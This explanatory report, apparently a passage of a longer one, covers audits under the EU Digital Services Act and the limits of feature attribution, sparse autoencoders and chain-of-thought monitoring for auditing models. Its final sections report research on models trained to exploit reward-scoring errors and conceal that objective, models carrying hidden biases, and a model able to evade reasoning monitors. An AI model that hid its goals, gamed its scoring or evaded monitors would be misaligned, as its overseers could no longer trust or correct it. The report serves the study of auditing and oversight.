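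Outside tests usually can't establish how common a problem is across a whole platform, because volunteers and purchased advertisements are not random samples. Researchers could measure this directly from the company's records, which would also show whether the ranking changed during a study.

Finding the cause usually takes inside access too. The transparent images worked without it because an advertiser controls exactly what it submits. For ordinary posts, an auditor would want the relevance scores that Imana and colleagues propose to make available, or a trial that changes one part of the ranking and leaves the rest alone. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, told AlgorithmWatch that audits done in collaboration with the platform would be most reliable, but that even with full access it was not yet clear how an audit would work or what it would report. The yearly audits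 under the DSA could use both kinds of evidence.

Even a normal trial inside the company can't show how posts would change if everyone moved to a chronological feed. Politicians and news organisations would have less reason to write posts that provoke replies, but when a trial moves only a few thousand people, or even 1% of users, everyone else is still writing for the ranked feed. The closest test would be to switch whole countries at once and compare them with others, which only the platform could do.

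## Compulsory audits of platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act

Auditors under the DSA get the inside access that independent researchers usually lack. Article 37 requires all very large platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year and to provide all relevant data, including data about their algorithms. Platforms have published audits for 2024, 2025 and 2026, though some of the 2026 reports are still to come. Most auditors have examined the platforms' procedures much more closely than their algorithms.

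### How an Article 37 audit works

Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, describe a process that begins with the platform examining itself:

1. The platform assesses the risks its service creates, every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 34 lists four kinds of risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and harm related to gender-based violence, public health and personal well-being. The platform must consider how its ranking, moderation and advertising systems contribute, and Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks.
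2. The platform chooses an auditor and pays for the audit. The fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months.
3. The auditor examines the risk assessment and also checks the platform's other duties under the DSA, such as handling complaints and labelling advertisements.
4. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion has to explain why, in what is known as a disclaimer of opinion.
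5. The platform replies in an "audit implementation report", where it either accepts the auditor's recommendations or gives its reasons for refusing.
6. The platform publishes the reports within three months of receiving the audit, and may black out sensitive passages.

Auditors aim for "reasonable assurance". FTI Consulting, the firm that wrote X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* in 2024, defined this as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee".

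### What auditors checked in 2024

EY, KPMG and Deloitte, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports and found that auditors mostly judged the risk assessments by procedure, checking that a platform had a documented process and a measure against each risk it identified. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies for deciding when a launch is important enough to require a risk assessment beforehand, but they did not say whether any particular launch should have triggered one. Power described the same focus on procedure in other kinds of audit.

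An auditor also has to decide what a vague legal duty requires. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that when EY audited Facebook, it used the text of the law as its criterion and added Meta's own definition where Meta had one. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

Article 38 requires platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook's version of this option did not stay selected. EY did not mention the problem in its audit. It had never set out what an effective choice would involve, so it had no criterion for judging whether Facebook offered one.

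EY stated that its audit of YouTube gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. EY did inspect documentation and code for YouTube's ranking system, and confirmed that the main factors matched those YouTube describes to the public. Outsiders could not have made this check. But it shows only that the public description names the right factors, not whether the feed spreads false claims or keeps children watching.

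The Commission's rules for these audits require auditors to test algorithms only when they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance. Holznagel thinks researchers, journalists and whistleblowers had already given plenty of reasons for doubt.

Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors checked the same duties in four reports:

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
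|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed ranks posts | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options, and found that the options had an influence | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not establish that the options changed the feed throughout the audit period, for lack of evidence on all the changes TikTok had made |
| Show minors no advertisements based on profiling | Reported that YouTube told minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or error rate | Accepted a user's stated age as "reasonable certainty" | Gave no conclusion on the broader duty to protect minors, which the Commission was investigating |
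| Target no advertisements using sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers cannot select such categories | Noted that advertisers are responsible by contract for the data they use | Checked that TikTok blocks advertisements containing forbidden keywords |

Under Meta's definition, a 12-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult. Meta's auditor accepted this reliance on users' stated ages, but X's auditor, FTI, criticised X for the same practice and warned that minors might see advertisements as a result.

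The checks on sensitive data cover only what advertisers choose or write. They don't test whether the delivery system itself steers ads toward particular groups, as Ali and colleagues found in 2019 that Facebook's did.

KPMG's admission about TikTok's feed is probably the most informative entry in the table, because the other auditors must have faced much the same difficulty. Solarova and colleagues report that TikTok got negative conclusions where KPMG acknowledged such limits, while YouTube and Meta got positive ones. Anyone comparing only the conclusions would think TikTok had done worse, when its auditor may just have been more candid. (Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports, so it is possible that confidential annexes describe better tests.)

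Solarova and colleagues recommend adding tests with sock-puppet accounts. An auditor could run accounts with stated ages of 14 to 17 and of 18 to 25, give them the same interests, and count the advertisements that match those interests over 20 days. If the younger accounts did not see significantly fewer, the researchers would conclude that the platform profiles minors. That rule needs changing, because it would wrongly find a law-abiding platform in violation whenever the test used too few accounts to detect a difference. The test also can't show what happens to children who lie about their age.

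Auditors used different methods to check even simple duties. Annabell's *DSA Audits* compared eight audits of whether platforms let users label posts they were paid to publish. All eight platforms passed, including X, which had no labelling tool and expected users to type hashtags such as #ad. The only step common to all eight audits was questioning the company's own staff. In five, the auditor also checked how visible the label was to other users. Only Deloitte stated a sample size, which was one video.

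### How X replaced its auditor

The Commission opened an investigation of X in December 2023, and X's handling of systemic risks was part of it. FTI reached conclusions on those duties anyway, and was the only first-round auditor to reach negative ones. It criticised X on several points:

- X had not fully assessed the risks of each of its ranking systems, and did not measure whether its safeguards worked.
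- X has a policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which it leaves up some borderline posts but limits how far they spread. X counted this only as a safeguard, and FTI thought it could also create risks.
- X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but did not produce the assessment.

FTI also noted that it had collected less evidence in some areas because X considered the information commercially or legally privileged. In practice, FTI therefore had less complete inside access than Article 37 suggests.

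FTI was stricter than the other auditors, but it also missed problems. It concluded that X's advertisement archive contained the information the law requires, including each advertisement's content and who paid for it. The Commission later fined X partly because the archive left out both.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. According to Albert, X argued that the Commission's investigation was still open, that the law was unclear, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X hired a different firm, BDO, for the second round of audits.

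BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers August 2024 to June 2025. BDO reached favourable conclusions on 51 of the 75 requirements it counted. It gave no conclusion on ten that the Commission was investigating, including those on risk assessment, risk reduction, the advertisement archive and researchers' access to public data.

For the other 14, BDO checked only the design of X's procedures, because X reported that it had no occasion to use them. One of the 14 is the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It would be surprising if a platform of X's size had come across no such user in ten months.

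BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the ten gaps, and wrote that the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". Both auditors therefore gave X the same overall result, although BDO found no breaches.

Albert calls the switch conspicuous because X could expect BDO to withhold its opinion where FTI had given one. The timing doesn't prove that X switched for this reason. The DSA lets platforms change auditors, and other EU audit rules require periodic changes. AliExpress, the only other platform from the first round to switch, moved from KPMG in 2024 to FTI by 2026, and FTI criticised it. Still, X ignored a critical auditor's recommendations, replaced the auditor and received a milder report, and nothing in Article 37 prevented this.

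### Why auditors withhold conclusions

EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its 2024 audit of Facebook, including those on risk assessment, the protection of minors and researchers' access to public data. KPMG skipped six provisions for TikTok. EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO belong to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition. The group advises that auditors should, in many cases, give no conclusion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating.

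The auditors' stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. BDO added that it could not obtain documents explaining the criteria behind the Commission's proceedings. Albert suspects that liability is another reason, because an auditor who calls a platform compliant could face legal or professional trouble if the Commission later disagrees. The law also gives auditors very little to measure a platform against, since it doesn't define how thorough a risk assessment must be.

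Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 allows an auditor to skip a duty because someone else is investigating it. If the evidence is sensitive, the platform can black it out in the published version. EY could not blame Facebook either, because EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel argues that an open investigation is a reason for doubt, and that under the Commission's rules doubts should lead to more testing.

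He also expects auditors to interpret the law, even if they sometimes disagree with one another, as lower courts do. Their disagreements would help regulators, platforms and critics work out what the duties mean.

Holznagel's argument about evidence is the stronger one. Auditors never see all the evidence, which is why they promise only reasonable assurance. FTI showed that an auditor can reach a conclusion and state in the same report that the conclusion doesn't prejudge the Commission's proceedings. Investigations and appeals can last for years, so the gaps could persist for as long as a platform's compliance is in serious doubt.

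The auditors' complaint about benchmarks is more reasonable. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a review of how seven platforms and search engines assess risks to elections and public debate, criticises the regulators for declining to set any standards in their first report on systemic risks.

The Commission could resolve much of this by stating whether auditors may leave such gaps. It began evaluating the DSA in December 2026, but *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (The Brussels Times, 2026) does not list audits among the evaluation's topics.

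### Did platforms improve in 2025 and 2026?

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that positive conclusions on individual duties rose from 72% in the first round of audits to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG is an auditor under the scheme, so it has an interest in the scheme looking successful.

Another weakness is that the comparison covers 19 services in the first year and 23 in the second. The percentages also appear to leave out the conclusions that auditors withheld, since positive, positive with comments and negative add up to 100.

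Withheld conclusions could make audit results look much better even if the platforms change nothing. Suppose auditors reach 72 positive conclusions, 17 positive with comments and 11 negative. If they withhold five of the negative conclusions the next year and nothing else changes, the negative share drops from 11% to about 6% (6 of 95), and the positive share rises from 72% to 76%. Something like this happened at X, where FTI reached negative conclusions on systemic risk and BDO later reached no conclusion. The published totals don't show how much of the overall improvement comes from withheld conclusions.

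The overall opinions are even less useful, because a single failure makes them negative. In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative one. The only wholly positive opinion went to Stripchat, a pornographic streaming site. Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions, but that figure may be inflated, because its auditor gave one judgement for each article of the law and KPMG applied that judgement to every duty in the article.

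A consumer group's test of advertisement archives allows a rough check on the auditors. KPMG reported that audit conclusions on maintaining an archive had moved toward positive for nearly all the platforms, though many still struggled to make their archives accessible. In June 2026 the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) examined the archives of AliExpress, Amazon, Google, Meta, TikTok, X and Zalando, and looked up randomly chosen advertisements. According to etailment's *DSA-Werbearchive* (2026), vzbv concluded that none fully complied with the law. Search worked poorly or not at all in every archive, and some entries were incomplete or wrong.

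The federation campaigns for consumers and may read the law more strictly than an auditor would. "Fully" is also a higher standard than the one auditors use, which is whether a platform complies in all material respects. But the federation tested whether a person could find a particular advertisement, which is the purpose of the archives.

The platforms' risk assessments give auditors few results to check. *From First to Second Iteration* found that the assessments published in late 2025 listed many safeguards but no baseline figures or measurable outcomes. The platforms mostly blamed bad actors for harm and seldom examined how their own ranking might contribute. A platform could publish figures for auditors to check, such as how much its ranking amplifies political posts, as Twitter did in 2021.

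The Commission has shown that it is possible to judge a risk assessment on its substance. In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu for not assessing its risks properly. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) summarises later preliminary findings, in which the Commission objected that Temu asks sellers for safety test reports on very few products and often doesn't check the reports it gets. Auditors could examine a platform's safeguards in a similar way.

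Many auditors withheld conclusions again in 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), a survey for Tech Policy Press, reports that KPMG did not assess how TikTok protects minors or lets users report illegal content, because regulators were investigating both. Deloitte excluded seven areas from its audit of the fashion marketplace Shein for the same reason. Comparing reports from different years has also become harder. Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments, cutting the page count by 45%, and changed how it scores risks.

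FTI still criticised its clients. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as "very low", but FTI found that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough. FTI also judged Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, and rejected its argument that checking every visitor's age would push people toward less safe sites.

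In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on the protection of minors, which give auditors more basis for judging compliance. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, a user's stated age is no longer sufficient on its own under these guidelines. They aren't binding, but they would make it harder for an auditor to accept a definition like Meta's without comment.

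Auditors will soon have to examine ChatGPT as well. It has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties for very large services, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). If its auditor also declines to give any assurance on the design and operation of algorithms, the audit will reveal little about how the model produces its answers.

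### What the audits did reveal

The audits have revealed some facts that outsiders could not easily have found. Platforms have to give auditors their internal benchmarks, and many of these appear in the published reports. Facebook, for instance, takes handling certain complaints in a "timely" way and "without undue delay" to mean within 72 hours. It treats someone as frequently posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then blocks the user in the country concerned for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, and regulators who agree with him can now challenge a specific number.

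Auditors also found operational failures. Platforms must promptly tell people who report content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. In 2025, 43% of audit conclusions on this duty were negative, up from 15% the year before. FTI reported that X appeared to enforce its rules differently for accounts that were verified or had large followings, and that X's compliance staff had struggled to assert their authority. An outside test might have detected the unequal enforcement, but only someone with access to the company could have learned about the compliance staff's difficulties.

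Some recommendations led to changes, or at least promises of them. According to Annabell, EY noticed that users couldn't label videos as paid promotion when uploading them through YouTube's mobile app, and YouTube agreed to add the option. Facebook promised to keep a central list of every place where such labels should appear. FTI recommended that X add a similar label, but X declined, citing FTI's positive conclusion as a reason.

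## Whether explanations of large models are true

Most DSA auditors have barely examined the models inside platforms' systems. An auditor who examined one closely would want faithful explanations of its outputs, but plausible explanations often aren't faithful. Researchers could refute TikTok's stated reasons for some recommendations because they knew everything their test account had done. They have no such readable record of the calculations inside a large model, so they usually have to test the methods that generate the explanations.

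### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs, giving each a share of the credit or blame. One of the most common methods, SHAP, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members:

share of input i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. The sum covers every possible S, and the fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula averages how much the output changes when i is revealed, across every order in which the inputs could be revealed one at a time.

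Suppose a lender's model uses only income and debt, and gives one applicant these approval scores:

| Known inputs | Approval score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.60 |
| Debt only | 0.30 |
| Income and debt | 0.20 |

With two inputs there are two possible orders, and each counts for half:

income = ½ × (0.60 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.20 − 0.30) = 0

debt = ½ × (0.30 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.20 − 0.60) = −0.30

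The shares add up to −0.30, the difference between the applicant's score and the starting score of 0.50. Income raises the score by 0.10 when her debt is unknown and lowers it by 0.10 when her debt is known, so the two effects cancel. Someone who saw only the shares would probably conclude that income made no difference. An auditor would want to know that the model marks down an indebted applicant because of her income, but couldn't learn this from the attribution.

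Professional researchers draw the same kind of conclusion. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that the rules for who could join a trial had no effect on the study's measure of survival.

### Methods that disagree

SHAP is one of many explanation methods, and data scientists often run several on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 21 said that they had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted toward a loan denial and a second explanation in which it counted against the denial.

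Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. The amount of disagreement depended on the kind of data:

- **Criminal records.** They trained a neural network on seven facts about each defendant in the COMPAS data. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two rankings of these facts ran in roughly opposite directions for some defendants.
- **News text.** Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words.
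- **Images.** Two methods that treat patches of a picture as inputs agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For two methods that work pixel by pixel, the correlation was 0.001, so their rankings were practically unrelated.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they answer somewhat different questions. Some measure the effect of a tiny change to an input, while others compare the case with an average one. But practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know. A lender that has to explain why it refused a loan could therefore run several methods and report whichever result looks best. Companies can also deliberately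 make explanations misleading.

Better methods may not remove the disagreement. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, argues that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are strongly correlated. If applicants with high salaries also tend to have high credit limits, one model may rely on salary and an equally accurate one on credit limits. A faithful ranking would differ between the two models, even if both made nearly the same decisions.

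### What an attribution can't guarantee

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a stronger result about methods that are both complete and linear, which include SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares it gives the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of comparison cases (the baseline). It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the share it would get from its effect alone.

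Suppose an auditor sees only the attribution and wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. The theorem shows that the auditor's chance of being right when the score rises with income, plus the chance of being right when it falls, can't exceed 1, where each chance is for the least favourable model of that kind. A coin flip already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. An auditor who is guaranteed to be right 90% of the time about rising scores can't be guaranteed to be right more than 10% of the time about falling ones.

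A model whose only input is income shows why. If the applicant scores 0.60 and the average applicant scores 0.50, completeness requires income's share to be 0.10. The share is the same whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant's level, because it depends on a comparison with people who may earn far more or far less. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same problem arises with many inputs. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, they can construct a model that has both.

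The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary around the applicant's value and the baseline includes values outside the range the auditor is asking about. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are this flexible, but a model that only adds up weighted inputs is not.

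The guarantee concerns the worst-case model, so attributions could still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of records and three of images. They checked whether attributions could show which way an output would move and whether the model was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, which look only at small changes around a given case, sometimes did much better on records, but no method did well on images.

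Auditors can get around the theorem in several ways. For a linear model, all the usual methods give the right answer, which is another reason to prefer simple models where they perform well enough. For a very small change to an input, the gradient (the slope of the output at that point) is reliable. A researcher who knows more about the model or its training data may be able to rule out the cases that cause the problem. The auditor can also skip attribution and instead change the input and run the model again.

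Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes. To detect whether a model responds to one input, the probability of success after n random trials is:

1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (L × δ))ⁿ

In this formula, ε is the smallest response the auditor cares about, δ is how far the input may change, and L is the steepest rate at which the model can respond. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five trials give a 92% chance of success. With ten inputs that can all change together, the auditor needs about 20,000 trials, which is manageable for someone who can query a credit model freely but not for someone who has to submit each application by hand. The auditor also needs a value for L, which an outsider may not know.

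### Looking inside a language model

Nobody can test a language model on every possible input, but an auditor with inside access can also examine its activations, the numbers it calculates while producing an output. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out from these activations how the model computes its outputs.

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate them:

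1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer, a list of thousands of numbers for each word or fragment of a word.
2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each list by adding up a small number of patterns, called features, from a much larger collection.
3. They look at the passages where each feature is strongest and give it a label, such as "AI regulation". Another language model often writes the labels.

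The training in the second step minimises this quantity:

(difference between the original and rebuilt activations)² + λ × (total strength of the features used)

The number λ sets the penalty for using features. If it is too low, the autoencoder uses so many features at once that the result is as hard to read as the original activations. If it is too high, the rebuilt activations leave out much of what the model computed.

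Features appeal to auditors because they might reveal something the auditors hadn't thought to look for, but it is much less clear that they correspond to what the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). A real language model may differ from this artificial data, but nobody has a list of its true features to check against.

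Sparse autoencoders have also done badly in practical use. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to recognise one particular thing, did better and needed little computation. Other attempts to use sparse autoencoders had also failed, for example at making a model forget selected knowledge, and the successes seemed narrow. The team gave fundamental research on them lower priority "for the moment". In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues likewise matched the results of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on several tasks, though they don't rule out that sparse autoencoders could help with others.

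These comparisons are less damaging to sparse autoencoders than they look, because a probe can only find what somebody has trained it to find. An auditor has to suspect that a chatbot treats conservatives differently before training a probe to check for it. A fair test of sparse autoencoders would therefore measure whether they help auditors find something unexpected.

### Tracing the steps

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tries to show how a model gets from one active feature to the next with attribution graphs, since a list of the features doesn't show this. In *Circuit Tracing*, its researchers replace part of the language model with a more readable component trained to imitate the original. They then run a prompt through this "replacement model" and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. For a prompt that asks for the capital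 of the state containing Dallas, a graph might have an arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "Texas" to "Austin".

Since the graph describes the replacement, researchers have to check it against the real model. They might suppress the "Texas" feature in the original and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. This test can provide good evidence about a single prompt, but a different prompt may need a different graph. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried, and said that its published examples were successes. An auditor can't select prompts this way, because the prompt whose output needs explaining may be among the other three quarters.

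In July 2026 Anthropic published a newer method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes it as a way to identify which concepts a model's activations are "poised to verbalize". Anthropic's researchers measure how a small change in each activation would affect what the model eventually writes, and average this effect over many contexts. The method is named after the Jacobian, the mathematical term for a table of such effects.

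The paper compares the concepts it finds with the "global workspace", the theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for report and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays automatic. Neuroscientists have given the comparison some outside scrutiny. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they discussed the work with one of its authors over several rounds, and that Anthropic changed the report partly in response.

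The lens could help an auditor whether or not the comparison with the brain is right, because it might reveal a concept that the model is ready to mention but hasn't written, such as the idea that it is being tested. However, finding a concept doesn't prove that it affected the answer. The lens would also miss influences that the model never gets ready to put into words, and according to the paper, most of the processing is of this kind.

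*How to train your model organism* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, trained medical models to carry a hidden bias and measured how much of it the lens revealed. In models with a racial bias, the lens revealed more when the model was more accurate at its medical task (a correlation of 0.49). In models with a gender bias, it revealed less when the model had kept more of its original conversational skill (a correlation of −0.40). An auditor who didn't already know the bias would find it hard to judge how far to trust a reading that showed no bias.

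### Finding behaviour that researchers planted

Researchers can test auditing tools by training a model to misbehave and asking people who don't know what it was trained to do to find the problem. In a 2025 exercise led by Samuel Marks of Anthropic, four teams investigated a model trained to exploit errors in how its trainers score answers, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and four teams, and researchers can't repeat the exercise with people who already know the answer.

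Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and has had extra training not to confess. The agent, based on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, questioned each one and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The success rate depended heavily on the tool that the agent had in addition to ordinary chat:

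| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, from many automatically written openings | 58.0% |
| The model writes what the user might say, in many conversations | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer that the tool has begun, for many questions | 51.6% |
| Researchers adjust the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools only put in text and read what comes out. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped in some cases, such as with models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. On one version of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features related to regulation, which led the agent to ask about it. But two of the text-based tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

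These results only slightly weaken the case for giving auditors a model's weights. The agent sometimes had the right clue and failed to use it. For example, when a model had learned to cheat on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder identified features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent still asked only general questions about coding. A more capable investigator might do better. The best text-based tools also need forms of access that an ordinary chat window doesn't provide, so a company would have to give auditors additional access even if it withheld the weights.

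Models that had learned the behaviour researchers planted from documents describing it were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. On the hardest group, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and the agent did worse with most of the tools than with chat alone. *How to train your model organism* found a similar inconsistency with medical models. All three of its inside tools helped auditors find a racial bias, but adjusting the activations made them worse at finding an age bias.

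Inside tools may lose some of their advantage when an auditor asks better questions. *Pando* (2026) controls for this by varying whether a model explains itself truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked at least as well as any inside method. When they were false or missing, the inside method that stood out was gradient-based attribution, which Bilodeau and colleagues had also found reliable for small changes. Auditors would most need inside access in these cases, but they can't know beforehand whether a model's explanations are truthful.

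### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

A planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find, because training a model on one narrow thing can leave traces in its activations even when the prompt is unrelated. Real faults usually have a cause somewhere in the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on such faults.

In 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short program, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of random numbers that a function would produce. The names of the function's two parameters, "max" and "min", misled the model because "max" did not set the maximum. When researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts.

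Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation. One AI system looks for odd behaviour in a target model's responses, mostly to real users' requests, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways to find the cause. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2. The researchers then gave other AI systems the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked them whether the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Some of these systems could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations, including sparse autoencoders.

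None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models or for any of the three systems making the predictions. The researchers also had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night trying to improve how the systems used the tools, without success. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool describes activations in ordinary sentences, and its output included a statement that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

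This is probably the best evidence so far on whether such tools can explain ordinary faults. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has no obvious interest in finding that its own tools don't help. The study has two important limits. The systems could read the activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The study also covers only behaviour that an edit to the prompt can explain, so an auditor could have found the answer without a tool that looks inside the model.

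Interpretability matters more where no such edit exists. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Developers already use these tools for such questions, and Karvonen and colleagues note that the developers' published safety reports usually hedge about how far to trust the results. If a tool fails on questions with known answers, its results call for even more caution when the answers are unknown.

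An auditor could also ask the model to explain its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, one small and one very large, to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and both improved considerably. But in a test on small models, a different model trained on the same data about the first did just as well, so there was no sign that a model could draw on private knowledge of its own workings. Models trained to explain themselves in free text often gave specific, confident and wrong explanations, which helped weak AI systems predict the model's behaviour but misled strong ones.

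### The reasoning that a model writes down

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text seems to give auditors the explanation that activations don't. Auditors have some reason to trust it, since a model may need the written steps to solve a long problem. Researchers can test whether the model uses these steps by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the written reasoning probably didn't produce it.

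Another common test puts a hint into the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and an honest chain of thought should mention the hint. Researchers then calculate:

mention rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

If a hint changed 100 answers and the reasoning mentioned it in 40 of them, someone who relied on the reasoning would miss the hint's influence on the other 60.

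*Lie to Me* (2026) surveys earlier studies and finds that results depend on the model, the task and the form of the reasoning. In one of these studies, three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models without that training, but the study tested only one kind of hint. Hints are also an unusually simple case. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points in tests with hints but by only 2 points on more general questions.

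*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for false reasoning without planting any hints. One way to detect it is to ask a question in two contradictory forms, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. A model that answers yes to both, with a different argument for each, can't be reporting how it reached both answers. Models trained to reason did better than others but were "still not entirely faithful".

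A chain of thought can be useful without being complete. Someone watching for sabotage only needs it to mention the sabotage. Researchers call this monitorability, and a model whose stated reasoning is accurate can still do badly on it by leaving out the important part. In *How to train your model organism*, how often a medical model mentioned its bias in writing had a correlation of 0.79 with how often auditors without inside access found the bias. Auditors who rely on text will therefore tend to catch the models that reveal their problems in what they write.

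Monitorability can also get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models. Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

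OpenAI says that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them. It has seen no sign of Astra hiding encoded reasoning in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. That is reassuring if the tests are sound, but a decline in monitorability makes it harder to notice when a model breaks a restriction that the tests didn't cover.

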